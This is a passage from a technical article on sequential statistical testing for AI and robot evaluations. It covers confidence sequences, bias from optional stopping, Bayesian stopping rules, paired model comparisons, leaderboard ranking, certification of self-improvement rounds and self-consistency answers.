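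These averages are too low. A verdict can't provide more information for distinguishing the two rates than the trials it is based on, so the KL divergence between the verdict's distributions at the two rates is at most the expected number of trials times the KL divergence per trial. For a regressed agent, the verdict's divergence is at least 0.9 · log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.95) = 2.38 and the divergence per trial is 0.0444, so the average must be at least 54 trials. The same calculation gives 54 for a good agent. The saving is therefore about half in both cases, not the 69% that *AgentAssay* reports for a regressed agent.

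The test takes longer when the agent's pass rate lies between the two rates, about 80 trials if it is 85%. Such an agent may receive either verdict, and neither counts as an error. The test suits an evaluator who doesn't mind which verdict an agent with a pass rate of 85% receives and who doesn't need an interval.

### When the budget ends first

If the assistant had refused 130 of 1,000 tasks, the two-outcome interval would be 9.5% to 17.2%. An evaluator whose budget ends there should report that interval and the verdict "undecided". Treating "undecided" as a pass would let an evaluator approve any assistant by running too few tasks. If the evaluator gets more money later, it can continue from task 1,001 without correcting for the earlier stop.

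Some budgets are too small to support any conclusion. With the two-outcome mixture, certifying a refusal rate below 15% takes at least 42 runs, even if the model never refuses. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) found that its certified stopping rule never triggers within a budget of 20 samples per query, so it saves no samples.

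A firm budget also helps because the evaluator doesn't have to allocate any of δ to runs that will never happen. One way to use this is to tune the bets to the budget. Against each candidate rate b, the sceptic puts half the dollar on a rate above b and half on a rate below it. The evaluator chooses the two rates so that the winning half reaches 1/δ exactly at run N if the observed share equals its rate. At run N, the resulting interval is no wider than the guaranteed interval for a single look, and the evaluator can also stop at any earlier run. For 100 refusals in 1,000 runs, this interval is 7.6% to 12.8%, compared with 6.9% to 13.8% for the mixture.

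Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, obtain narrower intervals by accepting a large-sample approximation. Their intervals cover every sample size from a first look at m to a last look at N. For a rate, the interval is

p̂ ± σ̂ · (m/n)^a · c/√m,

where p̂ is the observed share of the outcome and σ̂ = √(p̂(1−p̂)). The evaluator chooses the exponent a in advance. The constant c is the 95% quantile of the largest value of |W(s)| · s^(a−1) for s between 1 and N/m, where W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk.

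With a = 1/2, the half-width is the same number of standard errors at every look, about 2.8 for m = 100 and N = 1,000. With a = 1, it falls from 7.1 standard errors at the first look to 2.24 at the last, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Mathis and Waudby-Smith show that these are continuous versions of two clinical trial designs, Pocock's for a = 1/2 and O'Brien and Fleming's for a = 1. The original designs allow only a small number of planned looks. With ten equally spaced looks, Pocock's design uses 2.56 standard errors at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's uses 2.09 at the last.

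| Design, for N = 1,000 | Refusal rate after 100 refusals in 1,000 runs | Runs to certify "below 15%" if the share stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-outcome mixture, no maximum | 6.9% to 13.8% | 594 |
| Bets tuned to 1,000 runs | 7.6% to 12.8% | 416 |
| Confidence horizon, a = 1/2 | 7.3% to 12.7% | about 290 |
| Confidence horizon, a = 1 | 7.9% to 12.1% | 425 |
| One look, normal approximation | 8.1% to 11.9% | 1,000 |

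In simulations with uniformly distributed scores, confidence horizons were narrower than confidence sequences and had almost exactly the intended coverage. The paper also reports that confidence horizons reach a conclusion sooner on average than designs with a few planned looks, but that those designs are more likely to reach one before the budget ends.

The approximation needs a large m, which can be in the tens of thousands for rare outcomes. If the assistant crashes once in 1,000 runs on average, 90% of evaluations have no crash in the first 100 runs. In those evaluations, p̂ and σ̂ are both zero at run 100, so the 95% interval contains only zero and excludes the true rate of 0.001. The first two designs in the table don't have this problem.

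### What stopping does to the reported frequency

Suppose the true refusal rate is 10%. The evaluator starts with ten runs, stops if there were no refusals, and otherwise does ten more. With probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 the evaluation stops early and the reported rate is 0%. The other evaluations have 20 runs, and we can find their average without listing the cases. The first ten runs contribute one refusal on average over all evaluations, and all of those refusals fall in the evaluations that continue. The second ten happen with probability 0.651 and then contribute one refusal on average. The average reported rate over all evaluations is therefore

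(1 + 0.651)/20 = 8.3%.

Each run still has a 10% chance of ending in a refusal. The bias arises because evaluations with few refusals stop early, before later runs can correct them. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact size of the effect for any stopping time τ with a finite expected value:

bias = −Cov(p̂_τ, τ)/E[τ].

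In the example, evaluations with higher observed rates run longer, so the covariance is positive and the reported rate is too low on average. Stopping at the first refusal makes it too high. The reported rate is then 1/τ, which averages 0.1 · log(10)/0.9 = 25.6%, more than twice the true rate.

The limit rule has the same bias. If an evaluator bets on a rate of 10% and stops when the wealth reaches 20, the average reported rate is about 8.6%, according to a formula for Brownian motion that Shin and colleagues quote. The certificate is still valid, because stopping does not affect the coverage of the confidence set.

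*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that when an evaluation has a maximum sample size, runs that cross the boundary err in one direction and runs that reach the maximum err in the other. In the two-stage example, the average reported rate is 0% for evaluations that stop early and 12.7% for those that continue. Readers who see only the published certificates will therefore get too favourable a picture of the rates.

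The evaluator can avoid this by reporting the interval and the stopping rule with the observed share. If the decision depends on an unbiased estimate, they can add a fixed number of fresh runs after stopping and compute the share from those runs alone. Someone who combines many evaluations should divide the total number of refusals by the total number of runs, because the expected number of refusals equals the true rate times the expected number of runs. Averaging the reported rates would preserve the bias.

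### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Many Bayesians think that stopping based on the results requires no correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies this view to language model evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution over the unknown rate and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the refusal rate is b, a particular sequence with 100 refusals in 1,000 runs has probability b^100 · (1−b)^900. The decision to stop after run 1,000 depended on the outcomes and not directly on b, so it doesn't change how this probability varies with b. The posterior is therefore the same whether the evaluator planned 1,000 runs or stopped there because the result looked good, which is known as the Stopping Rule Principle.

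With a uniform prior, the posterior after these 1,000 runs is Beta(101, 901). *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026), another proposal for sequential testing, summarises such posteriors by their highest-density interval, the shortest interval with a given posterior probability. Here the 95% highest-density interval is 8.2% to 12.0%, about half as wide as the interval from the mixture.

Pilditch's tool, optstop, stops an evaluation when a 97% credible interval is narrower than a target width, which was five percentage points in the main experiment. That experiment combined three kinds of score with three levels of performance, giving nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average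 and 2.2 at most.

These results show that the full runs were longer than a five-point target required. They don't test whether the intervals contain the true rates, because the reference was the full run, which includes the trials collected before stopping. In a separate simulation with known true rates and fixed sample sizes, the 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, so stopping did not cause the shortfall. The likely reason is that the intervals describe the average success rate on the questions tested, while the true rate was the average over the population from which the simulation drew those questions. The choice of questions added as much variance as the answers did, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2, which lowers the expected coverage to 82%.

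The prior can also matter when a rate is close to zero. In synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without its safeguard for rare successes stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, probably because its prior centres on 50%. With the safeguard, which multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Pilditch set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% for this experiment. The default threshold is 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

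### What each guarantee covers

The two approaches give different guarantees. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 assistants and knows that 900 of them refuse 10% of tasks and 100 refuse 15%, but not which ones. A Bayesian evaluator certifies an assistant when the posterior probability that it belongs to the 10% group reaches 95%. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to reach 2.11. With unlimited runs, all 900 good assistants pass. For a bad assistant, the likelihood ratio is a test martingale, and it reaches 2.11 with a probability of about 46%. About 46 of the 946 certificates are therefore wrong, which is within the 5% limit even though the evaluator checked after every run. However, each bad assistant had nearly an even chance of passing.

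With a confidence sequence at δ = 0.05, each bad assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the mix of assistants. But this doesn't limit the share of certificates that are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 assistants were bad, up to 45 of them could pass on average, along with the 100 good ones, so up to 31% of the certificates would be wrong. The Bayesian guarantee fails when the prior is wrong. If half of the assistants were bad and the Bayesian started from odds of 9 to 1, about 230 of 730 certificates would be wrong.

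Mohandas confuses the two guarantees. He claims in a lemma that after a "feasible" verdict, the next answer is a hallucination with at most the permitted probability. The proof assumes that the confidence interval is correct, which a "feasible" verdict does not ensure. If a question's true hallucination rate is 50% and the permitted rate is 40%, every "feasible" verdict is wrong, and half of the answers that follow one are hallucinations.

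The Bayesian guarantee therefore requires a prior that describes how often each rate actually occurs. Most evaluators use a convenient default instead. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue that Bayesian methods can lose their resistance to optional stopping with such priors. They distinguish four types of prior, ranging from those for which optional stopping is harmless to those it affects severely. Priors that depend on the data are a clear example of the problem. optstop uses one to decide whether to stop repeating a single question, and Pilditch acknowledges that the Stopping Rule Principle does not strictly apply there. optstop's prior for the overall rate is fixed.

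An evaluator can also use a Bayesian quantity and still control the error rate, by stopping when the mixture's wealth, which is a Bayes factor, reaches 1/δ. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) recommends neither the credible interval nor the confidence sequence over the other, because they are suited to different questions. It shows that, for normally distributed data, the credible interval excludes a value by the time the Bayes factor against that value reaches 1/δ, and can exclude it earlier. In the running example, a refusal rate of 13% is outside the credible interval but inside the confidence sequence. An evaluator who stops and rejects 13% at that point is relying on the prior.

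## Comparing two or more models or policies

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a new version of the assistant completes more tasks than the old one. The simplest method is to compute a separate confidence sequence for each version at error level δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, both sequences contain the true completion rates at every sample size, so the evaluator can conclude that one version is better as soon as the two intervals no longer overlap. The method also works for average scores, and it needs no assumption about how the two versions' results are related.

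Waiting for the two versions' intervals to separate is slow. Suppose the old version completes 700 of 1,000 tasks and the new one completes 750. With the two-outcome mixture at δ/2 = 0.025, the old version's interval extends up to 75.2% and the new version's extends down to 69.6%, so they overlap. If the observed rates stay at 70% and 75%, the intervals separate only after about 5,000 tasks per version.

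The intervals overlap for so long because each allows for a large error on its own, even though two large errors in opposite directions are much less likely than one. If each version is run on its own independently drawn tasks, the evaluator can stop sooner by testing pairs of rates. For each candidate pair (a, b), the evaluator multiplies the old version's wealth against a by the new version's wealth against b. The product is also a test martingale, and the evaluator can declare the new version better once the product reaches 1/δ for every pair in which a is at least b. This takes about 3,480 tasks per version.

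### Wins, ties and losses

Giving both versions the same tasks saves much more. Suppose that, of 1,000 tasks, both versions complete 660, only the new one completes 90, only the old one completes 40, and neither completes 210. Each task is now a win, a tie or a loss for the new version, with counts (90, 870, 40). This is a categorical distribution with three outcomes, so every bound in the earlier sections applies. The difference between the completion rates is p_win − p_loss.

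To find out which version is better, the evaluator can ignore the ties. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is a win with probability 1/2. A sceptic who bets only on these tasks, with uniform weights over the possible win probabilities, has the following wealth after w wins and l losses:

2^(w+l) / ((w+l+1) · C(w+l, w)).

Eight straight wins are enough to raise the wealth above the 20 dollars needed at δ = 0.05. With 90 wins and 40 losses, the wealth is about 1,950 dollars. If the shares of wins and losses had been constant throughout, the wealth would have passed 20 dollars after about 500 tasks.

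| Design | Tasks until a verdict | Runs, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals at δ/2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Independent tasks, wealths multiplied | 3,480 | 6,960 |
| Shared tasks, exact set for win, tie and loss | 1,044 | 2,088 |
| Shared tasks, wins against losses | 500 | 1,000 |

The exact set in the third row needs more tasks because it covers all three probabilities jointly. It also bounds the size of the difference, whereas the count of wins against losses shows only the direction. After 1,000 tasks, the exact set puts the new version's advantage between −0.1 and 10.4 percentage points.

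Using the same tasks for both versions helps most when the versions tend to fail the same ones. If they failed independently, there would be 22.5% wins and 17.5% losses, and the last design would need about 1,950 tasks instead of 500. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured this effect with simulated models that answered up to 4,000 questions. For two models 7.5 points apart, the median share of questions needed to reach a verdict fell from 28% with independent scores to 9% with strongly correlated ones. Negative correlation delays the verdict because it makes the score differences vary more.

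Khosravi and Huo's sceptic multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(x − y) after each task, where x and y are the two models' scores. If the completion rates differ by Δ and a share ρ of tasks are not ties, the best bet is λ = Δ/ρ, which is 0.38 in the example. A constant bet more than about twice the best one loses wealth in the long run, so it may never identify the better model. Khosravi and Huo average over five bets between 0.03 and 0.5, which works as long as Δ/ρ is above about 0.015. The uniform mixture over win probabilities has no such lower limit.

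### A stopping rule for a fixed maximum number of trials

Robot comparisons are limited to far fewer trials because someone must reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) introduces a test called STEP for this setting. Its null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one. The evaluator fixes the error level and the maximum number of trials per policy, N, before the first trial.

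After n trials of each policy, STEP assigns each possible pair of success counts a probability of stopping and declaring the new policy better. A linear program maximizes the sum of these probabilities, subject to the constraint that if the policies are equally good, the probability of a false verdict by trial n is at most δn/N. The program enforces this constraint for about 100 values of the common success rate. Equal rates are the hardest case, so cases where the new policy is worse need no separate check. The program gives priority to pairs of counts that rarely occur under equal rates, since stopping at these pairs adds least to the probability of a false verdict.

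The program for trial n depends on the stopping rule for the earlier trials, so a computer solves the programs in order before the experiment begins. Maximising the number of stopping points is a proxy for minimising the expected number of trials, so the claim that STEP is nearly optimal rests on simulations and on comparison with an oracle. The oracle is a sequential probability ratio test tuned to the observed success rates, which an evaluator would not know in advance.

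The table shows how many trials per policy each test needed. The anytime-valid test, by Turner and Grünwald, needs no maximum number of trials, while Lai's test has one and relies on a normal approximation. The first two rows come from experiments on real robots with N = 50 and δ = 0.05, and the others come from simulations with N = 500 and δ = 0.01.

| Task | Success rates | Anytime-valid | Lai | STEP | Oracle |
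|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 20 | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 33 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 192 | 125 | 131 | 128 |
| Stack a cube | 0% and 3% | 329 | 417 | 225 | 135 |

The choice of test hardly matters for large differences, and STEP's advantage comes from the last two tasks. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials, based on totals over the three simulated tasks of 392 for STEP and 578 for Lai's test. The anytime-valid test needed 554. These totals come from a single sequence of results per task. When they generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP averaged 499 trials, Lai's test 672 and the anytime-valid test 606. On average, STEP therefore needed 26% fewer trials than Lai's test and 18% fewer than the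 anytime-valid test.

In two further robot experiments, no test reached a decision after 100 trials per policy, although the observed rates differed by eight and nine points. Snyder and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting such differences takes about 500 trials. With STEP, the evaluator must plan for that many from the start, because the test has used up its whole error level by trial N. With a test martingale, the evaluator can keep adding trials as long as the budget allows.

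Snyder and colleagues also used the three simulated tasks to test whether one policy was better on all of them. They ran each test at an error level of 0.01 and added these up to a combined level of 0.03. The combined level is actually 0.01, because if the policy is not better on some task, the conclusion that it is better on all three can be reached only if the test for that task is wrong. They could therefore have run each test at 0.03 and stopped earlier.

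### Graded outcomes in place of success or failure

Binary scoring counts a robot that completes nine-tenths of a task as a failure, the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, which compares policies by scores between 0 and 1. These can be continuous or take a few values, such as the share of subtasks completed. After each pair of trials, the sceptic multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x − y), as in Khosravi and Huo's method, where x is now the new policy's score and y the old one's. N-SCORE sets λ by sorting the earlier scores into bins and finding the bet that would make the wealth grow fastest if future scores followed the binned distribution. As with any betting strategy, a poor choice of λ slows the test but doesn't make it invalid.

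The proof of the paper's main theorem establishes the usual guarantee, which limits how often the test declares a new policy better when it is not. The theorem's wording instead describes the Bayesian guarantee from the previous section, a bound on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better.

Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to recorded trials from an earlier study of robot manipulation, which had graded every task in six to eight steps. They compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on a single task, at δ = 0.05. The evaluation covered five simulated tasks, with up to 200 trials per policy, and five real-robot tasks, with up to 50 trials per policy.

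| Trials, both policies | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| All planned trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, graded | 598 | 286 |

When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP needed fewer of them than N-SCORE, as expected of a test designed for that case. Using graded scores made a much larger difference than the choice of test. In a simulated task with vegetables, graded scores led to a verdict after 38 trials per policy, compared with 154 for STEP. Two real-robot tasks reached a verdict only with graded scores. One simulated and one real task remained undecided with every method.

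Finer outcomes can speed up a test or slow it down. The wealth grows at a rate of roughly Δ²/(2D), where Δ is the difference in average score and D is the average squared difference between paired scores. Suppose a task has two stages, and finishing only the first earns half a point. The old policy finishes the first stage in 50% of trials and both stages in 10%. If the new policy finishes the first stage in 80% of trials and both in 16%, the graded test accumulates evidence about nine times as fast as a binary test that counts only finishing both. But if the new policy finishes the first stage in 50% and both in 20%, the graded test is about four times slower, because the half points add variation without adding any difference between the policies.

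One policy can have a higher average score than another but a lower success rate, so the verdict can depend on which measure is used. The evaluator must choose the measure before the first trial.

On the graded robot tasks, N-SCORE performed about as well as a test derived from the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real robots. With continuous rewards from simulated control problems, N-SCORE reduced the total for one pair of learning algorithms from 1,758 trials to 894. The pendulum-balancing problem accounted for 820 of the 864 trials saved.

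### Splitting δ over many systems

With M systems, the evaluator can give each one a confidence sequence at δ/M, which raises every threshold by log M. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare the systems in pairs on shared tasks and give each of the M(M−1)/2 pairs an equal share of δ. The number of tasks each comparison needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. In the earlier example with 90 wins and 40 losses per 1,000 tasks, a single comparison took about 500 tasks. It would take about 1,070 as one of the 190 comparisons among 20 models, and about 1,700 as one of the 77,815 comparisons among 395 models.

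Khosravi and Huo turn such comparisons into ranks. If the evaluator has certified that a given model is worse than *a* of the *M* models and better than *b* of them, its rank lies between *a* + 1 and *M* − *b*. If the certified comparisons are all correct, then all the rank intervals are too, so computing them uses no more of δ.

They also reduce the correction for the number of pairs. Their method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordered pair of models, a sceptic bets that the first is better than the second. If an ordering is true, the bets that contradict it should not make money, so the method eliminates the ordering when the average wealth of those bets reaches 1/δ. It averages the wealths instead of multiplying them because the models answer the same questions, which makes the wealths dependent, and a product of dependent wealths need not be fair.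 As with the candidates p in a confidence sequence, the method can test each ordering at the full δ. The evaluator certifies that one model beats another once the method has eliminated every ordering that disagrees.

Counting ties, three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so comparing many models requires integer programming or a faster rule that may certify slightly fewer comparisons. In simulations with six models, the method certified about 7% more correct comparisons than splitting δ equally after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000.

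### Ranking 395 language models

The first of four experiments by Khosravi and Huo tested the effect of checking a leaderboard repeatedly. Six simulated models answered 2,000 questions, and the evaluator computed rank intervals at 200 equally spaced looks. The table gives the share of 5,000 repetitions in which at least one look produced a false claim that one model was better than another. The two fixed-sample methods used standard paired tests with a correction for the number of pairs.

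| True abilities | Exact paired test | Normal approximation | Anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With a single planned look at six equal models, the fixed-sample methods were wrong in 3.3% and 3.6% of repetitions, so repeated looks caused the excess errors.

The second experiment used the recorded answers of 395 language models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The largest benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The questions arrived in random order, and a claim counted as true if it held on the complete benchmark. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified 86% of the true differences among all 395 models, but only 50% of those among the best twenty. On two smaller benchmarks, it had certified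 2% or less of the differences among the best twenty. One of the 900 runs with selected groups of eight or twenty models produced a false claim, and none of the 300 runs with all 395 models did.

Many users only need to know which models are near the top. In the third experiment, the evaluator stopped running each model as soon as the data settled whether it was among the best three. This took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation for all 395 models, or about 340,000 answers instead of 5.5 million. Most models are far from third place, so they could be stopped almost immediately. The best twenty needed 31% of their full evaluation. On the other five benchmarks, the full set of models needed between 15% and 47%, and on four of them a few models near the boundary remained unsettled. Much of the reduction comes from stopping each model separately. In a simulation with twenty models, this took 22% of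 a full evaluation, compared with 84% when every model had to continue until it was settled for all of them whether they were in the top three.

The fourth experiment measured how many fewer differences a method certifies when it allows looks at any time. At one planned look halfway through each benchmark, the anytime-valid method certified at least as many differences among the best twenty as the strongest fixed-sample method on five of the six benchmarks, and was four points behind on the sixth. This comparison favours the anytime-valid method, because only that method adjusts for half of a finite benchmark being already known. A fixed-sample method with the same adjustment could use standard errors about 29% smaller. At a quarter of the benchmark, where the adjustment matters less, the fixed-sample methods led by up to eight points. A simulation with unlimited questions, where no such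 adjustment applies, gives a cleaner estimate. With several near ties among six models, the anytime-valid method certified 11.6 of 15 differences on average after 2,000 questions, compared with 12.0 for the fixed-sample methods.

The evaluator must fix the set of models in advance and may not choose the next question based on earlier answers. The method does not apply to leaderboards built from votes between pairs of models, because voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no true ranking exists.

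### Successive versions of one system

Suppose a developer improves an assistant in rounds. In each round, they write eight edited versions, test each against the current one, keep the best and start again. If none of the eight is an improvement and each test has an error level of 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one in a round can be as high as 40%.

Splitting δ over all the comparisons solves this only if each round starts with new evidence. Suppose all eight versions have a true completion rate of 70%. After 1,000 tasks each, the best of them will show about 72.1% by chance. If the developer carries its results into the next round, the new current version starts with a measured rate about two points too high. The martingale argument also fails, because the developer chose the version for its results on those same tasks. The developer may also base the next edits on particular tasks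 that the assistant failed, so the edited versions' results on those tasks are weak evidence of how they will do on new ones.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting its claim to average scores on a fixed list of tasks and drawing a new random order of the tasks in each round. The evaluator draws this order after the developer has written the new versions, when each version's score on each task is already a fixed number, even if nobody has looked at it yet. The evaluator then reads the scores in that order until the confidence sequences settle the round. Because earlier results cannot influence the new order, even if they influenced which versions exist, round j gives a wrong verdict with probability at most its share of δ, whatever happened before. The shares are 6δ/(π²j²), as in the union bound over sample sizes. At δ = 0.05, the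 first round receives 3.0% and the eighth 0.05%.

Each round ends with an accepted version, with the conclusion that none is good enough, or with no decision if the budget runs out. Half of the round's share covers wrong acceptances. With K new versions, each receives 1/K of that half, even if it must meet requirements on several groups of tasks. This is enough because, as in the comparison of robots on three tasks, a wrong acceptance requires an error on a particular requirement that the version fails.

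The evaluator can still use earlier results as predictions to reduce the number of scores they read. Before drawing the order of the tasks, the evaluator predicts the score difference between each new version and the current one on every task. The sceptic then bets on the prediction errors. The evaluator knows the sum of all the predictions, so they can compute the average error on the remaining tasks under any hypothesis about the total difference. The bets are therefore fair however bad the predictions are. In a test, perfect predictions reduced the number of scores read by 45%, and predictions with the wrong sign increased it by 6%.

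Wang and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrite its own instructions in six series of eight rounds. Each round had eight new versions and 3,000 tasks, half mathematics problems and half MMLU questions. A version qualified if it gained at least two points in mathematics and lost no more than two on MMLU. The method settled every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, compared with 23.2% without predictions, and all 384 verdicts were correct. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no version qualified.

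These guarantees require the random order. On public benchmark data, a fixed reading order led to wrong verdicts in 20.8% of the decided rounds.

Many self-improvement programs accept an edit after testing it on a handful of tasks. In the recorded rounds, a rule based on three mathematics tasks, with a check for losses on a few MMLU questions, accepted a non-qualifying version in 57.8% of the runs. With ten tasks, it did so in 78.6%. The rate probably rose because a test on three tasks often ends in a tie, which the rule treats as a rejection.

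Wang and colleagues also ran a separate series of improvements under each rule, three times, with the same number of task runs for each rule. The three-task rule accepted 22 edits, 18 of which did not qualify, and its final versions scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics than the original. The certified method accepted three edits, all of which qualified, and gained 11.2 points. Scoring every version on every task gained only 5.3 points, because the task runs were enough for four rounds instead of twelve. The difference between these last two methods is 5.9 points and twice its standard error is 5.8 points, so three repetitions barely distinguish them.

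The guarantee does not extend to tasks outside the list. On 500 new mathematics problems per series, the final instructions raised the score by 4.9 points on average, with a standard error of 1.9. One series gained 13.8 points, and the other five averaged about 3. The permitted loss on MMLU applies to each round separately, so a long series could lose two points with every accepted edit and still pass every test. A developer who plans many rounds should therefore also compare each new version with the original. No series here accepted more than two edits, and the average score on new MMLU questions rose by 0.4 points.

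## Certifying the most common answer when the categories are not known in advance

A language model asked the same question many times will usually give several different answers. Many systems return the most frequent one, a method called self-consistency. An evaluator may want to certify that this answer is also the model's most probable one, since it could have come out ahead by chance.

Suppose 100 samples produce five answers, A to E, with counts 40, 18, 16, 14 and 12, and the evaluator wants to certify A as the most common answer at δ = 0.05. The next sample could add a sixth answer, and for free-form text there may be no upper limit on k, the number of possible answers.

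Standard methods need such a limit. Let Δ be the lead of the most probable answer over its strongest rival. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show that after a fixed number n of samples, the most frequent answer is the wrong one with probability at most

(k − 1) · exp(−nΔ²/2),

which adds up one application of Hoeffding's inequality for each rival. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, give a sequential test. A sceptic bets only on samples that show one of the two leading answers, as with wins and losses in the previous section, and the evaluator stops when the wealth reaches (k − 1)/δ. Jain and colleagues prove that the joint mixture set with uniform weights never certifies an answer sooner than this comparison does.

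If the shares stay the same, their test certifies A after about 150 samples for k = 5 and about 290 for k = 1,000. A generous guess at k is therefore practical. Without a limit on k, however, the threshold is infinite, and the evaluator can't substitute the number of answers seen so far, because that number depends on the data.

### Testing one named answer against every rival

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removes k from the problem by having the evaluator name the target answer before sampling. The method has three parts.

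For each rival, a sceptic bets that the target is more probable. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ when the target appears and by 1 − λ when the rival appears, and other answers leave it unchanged. After n_A appearances of the target and n_a of the rival, it is

(1 + λ)^(n_A) · (1 − λ)^(n_a).

Khosravi and Huo use this bet to compare two models. The wealth is a test supermartingale if the rival is at least as probable as the target. As in their method, the sceptic divides the initial dollar among several values of λ.

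The evaluator certifies the target only after rejecting every rival. The wealth is smallest against the most frequent rival, so checking the runner-up is enough. As with the robots tested on three tasks, the evaluator does not need to correct for the number of comparisons, because a false certificate requires rejecting one particular rival that is at least as probable as the target.

To handle rivals that have not appeared, CITE computes a lower limit on the target's probability and an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. It certifies the target only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit. The two limits and the test against the runner-up each receive δ/3, so the wealth against the runner-up must reach 3/δ = 60.

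CITE has probability at most δ of ever certifying a target that is not the unique most probable answer, no matter how many answers are possible or when the evaluator stops.

In the example, suppose the sceptic splits the dollar equally among λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. After 100 samples, the wealth against B is 26 dollars, most of it from λ = 0.4. This is less than 60, so CITE continues. If the answers kept the same shares, it would stop after about 122 samples. Unseen answers would not delay stopping, since each has a probability of at most 6.6%, far below any reasonable lower limit for A.

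### The runner-up test is enough

CITE doesn't need the separate treatment of unseen answers. An unseen rival has a count of zero, so the wealth against it is at least as large as the wealth against the runner-up. The wealth against an unseen rival is also a test supermartingale from the first sample, even if the evaluator has never thought of that rival. A false certificate therefore requires the wealth against one particular rival to reach the threshold, which has probability at most δ by Ville's inequality.

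The proof by Ota and colleagues divides δ into three shares because it handles seen and unseen rivals separately. An evaluator can instead use all of δ for the runner-up test, setting the runner-up's count to zero if no rival has appeared. This lowers the threshold from 60 to 20, so the 26 dollars from the first 100 samples are enough to certify A.

| Method, if the shares stay at 40, 18, 16, 14 and 12% | Samples to certify A |
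|---|---|
| Minimum expected number for any valid test | 70 |
| Runner-up test with all of δ | 94 |
| CITE | 122 |
| Jain and colleagues, k = 5 | 150 |
| Jain and colleagues, k = 1,000 | 290 |

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also propose the Martingale Majority Certificate, a sequential test that doesn't require k to be known. It requires the leader to beat both the runner-up and all remaining answers combined. In the example, C, D and E together have 42% and A has 40%, so the test would probably never certify A.

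Their test and that of Jain and colleagues let the data choose the leader, but CITE needs a target named in advance. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version with a data-chosen target could be as fast. The evaluator can choose the target from a pilot sample and test it on fresh samples, as in the experiments of *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026). If the pilot suggests the wrong answer, the test will most likely never certify it, and the evaluator has to start again with a new share of δ.

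Naming the target from a pilot also makes certification possible with few samples. The stopping rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* needs at least 53 samples at δ = 0.05, even if all of them agree. With the bets above, the runner-up test needs eight identical answers, or nine including one pilot sample, which fits within that paper's budget of 20 samples.

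### Stopping times in theory and in experiments

Let p_A be the target's probability. Ota and colleagues prove that CITE's expected number of samples is at most of order

(log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ))/Δ² + (log(1/δ) + log(1/p_A))/p_A,

provided the sceptic's values of λ include suitable ones. The number of categories does not appear. They also prove that for any test with the same guarantee, the worst case is at least of order

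log(1/δ) · (p_A/Δ² + 1/p_A).

The first term of the lower bound is the number of samples needed to rule out a distribution in which the target and its strongest rival have swapped probabilities. The second term comes from a distribution in which half of the target's probability belongs to an answer that has not appeared yet. Only appearances of the target are evidence against that distribution, and each one multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2. Ruling it out therefore takes at least log(1/δ)/(p_A log 2) samples on average, or about 11 for A. The upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms unless p_A is small, in which case their first terms differ by a factor of p_A.

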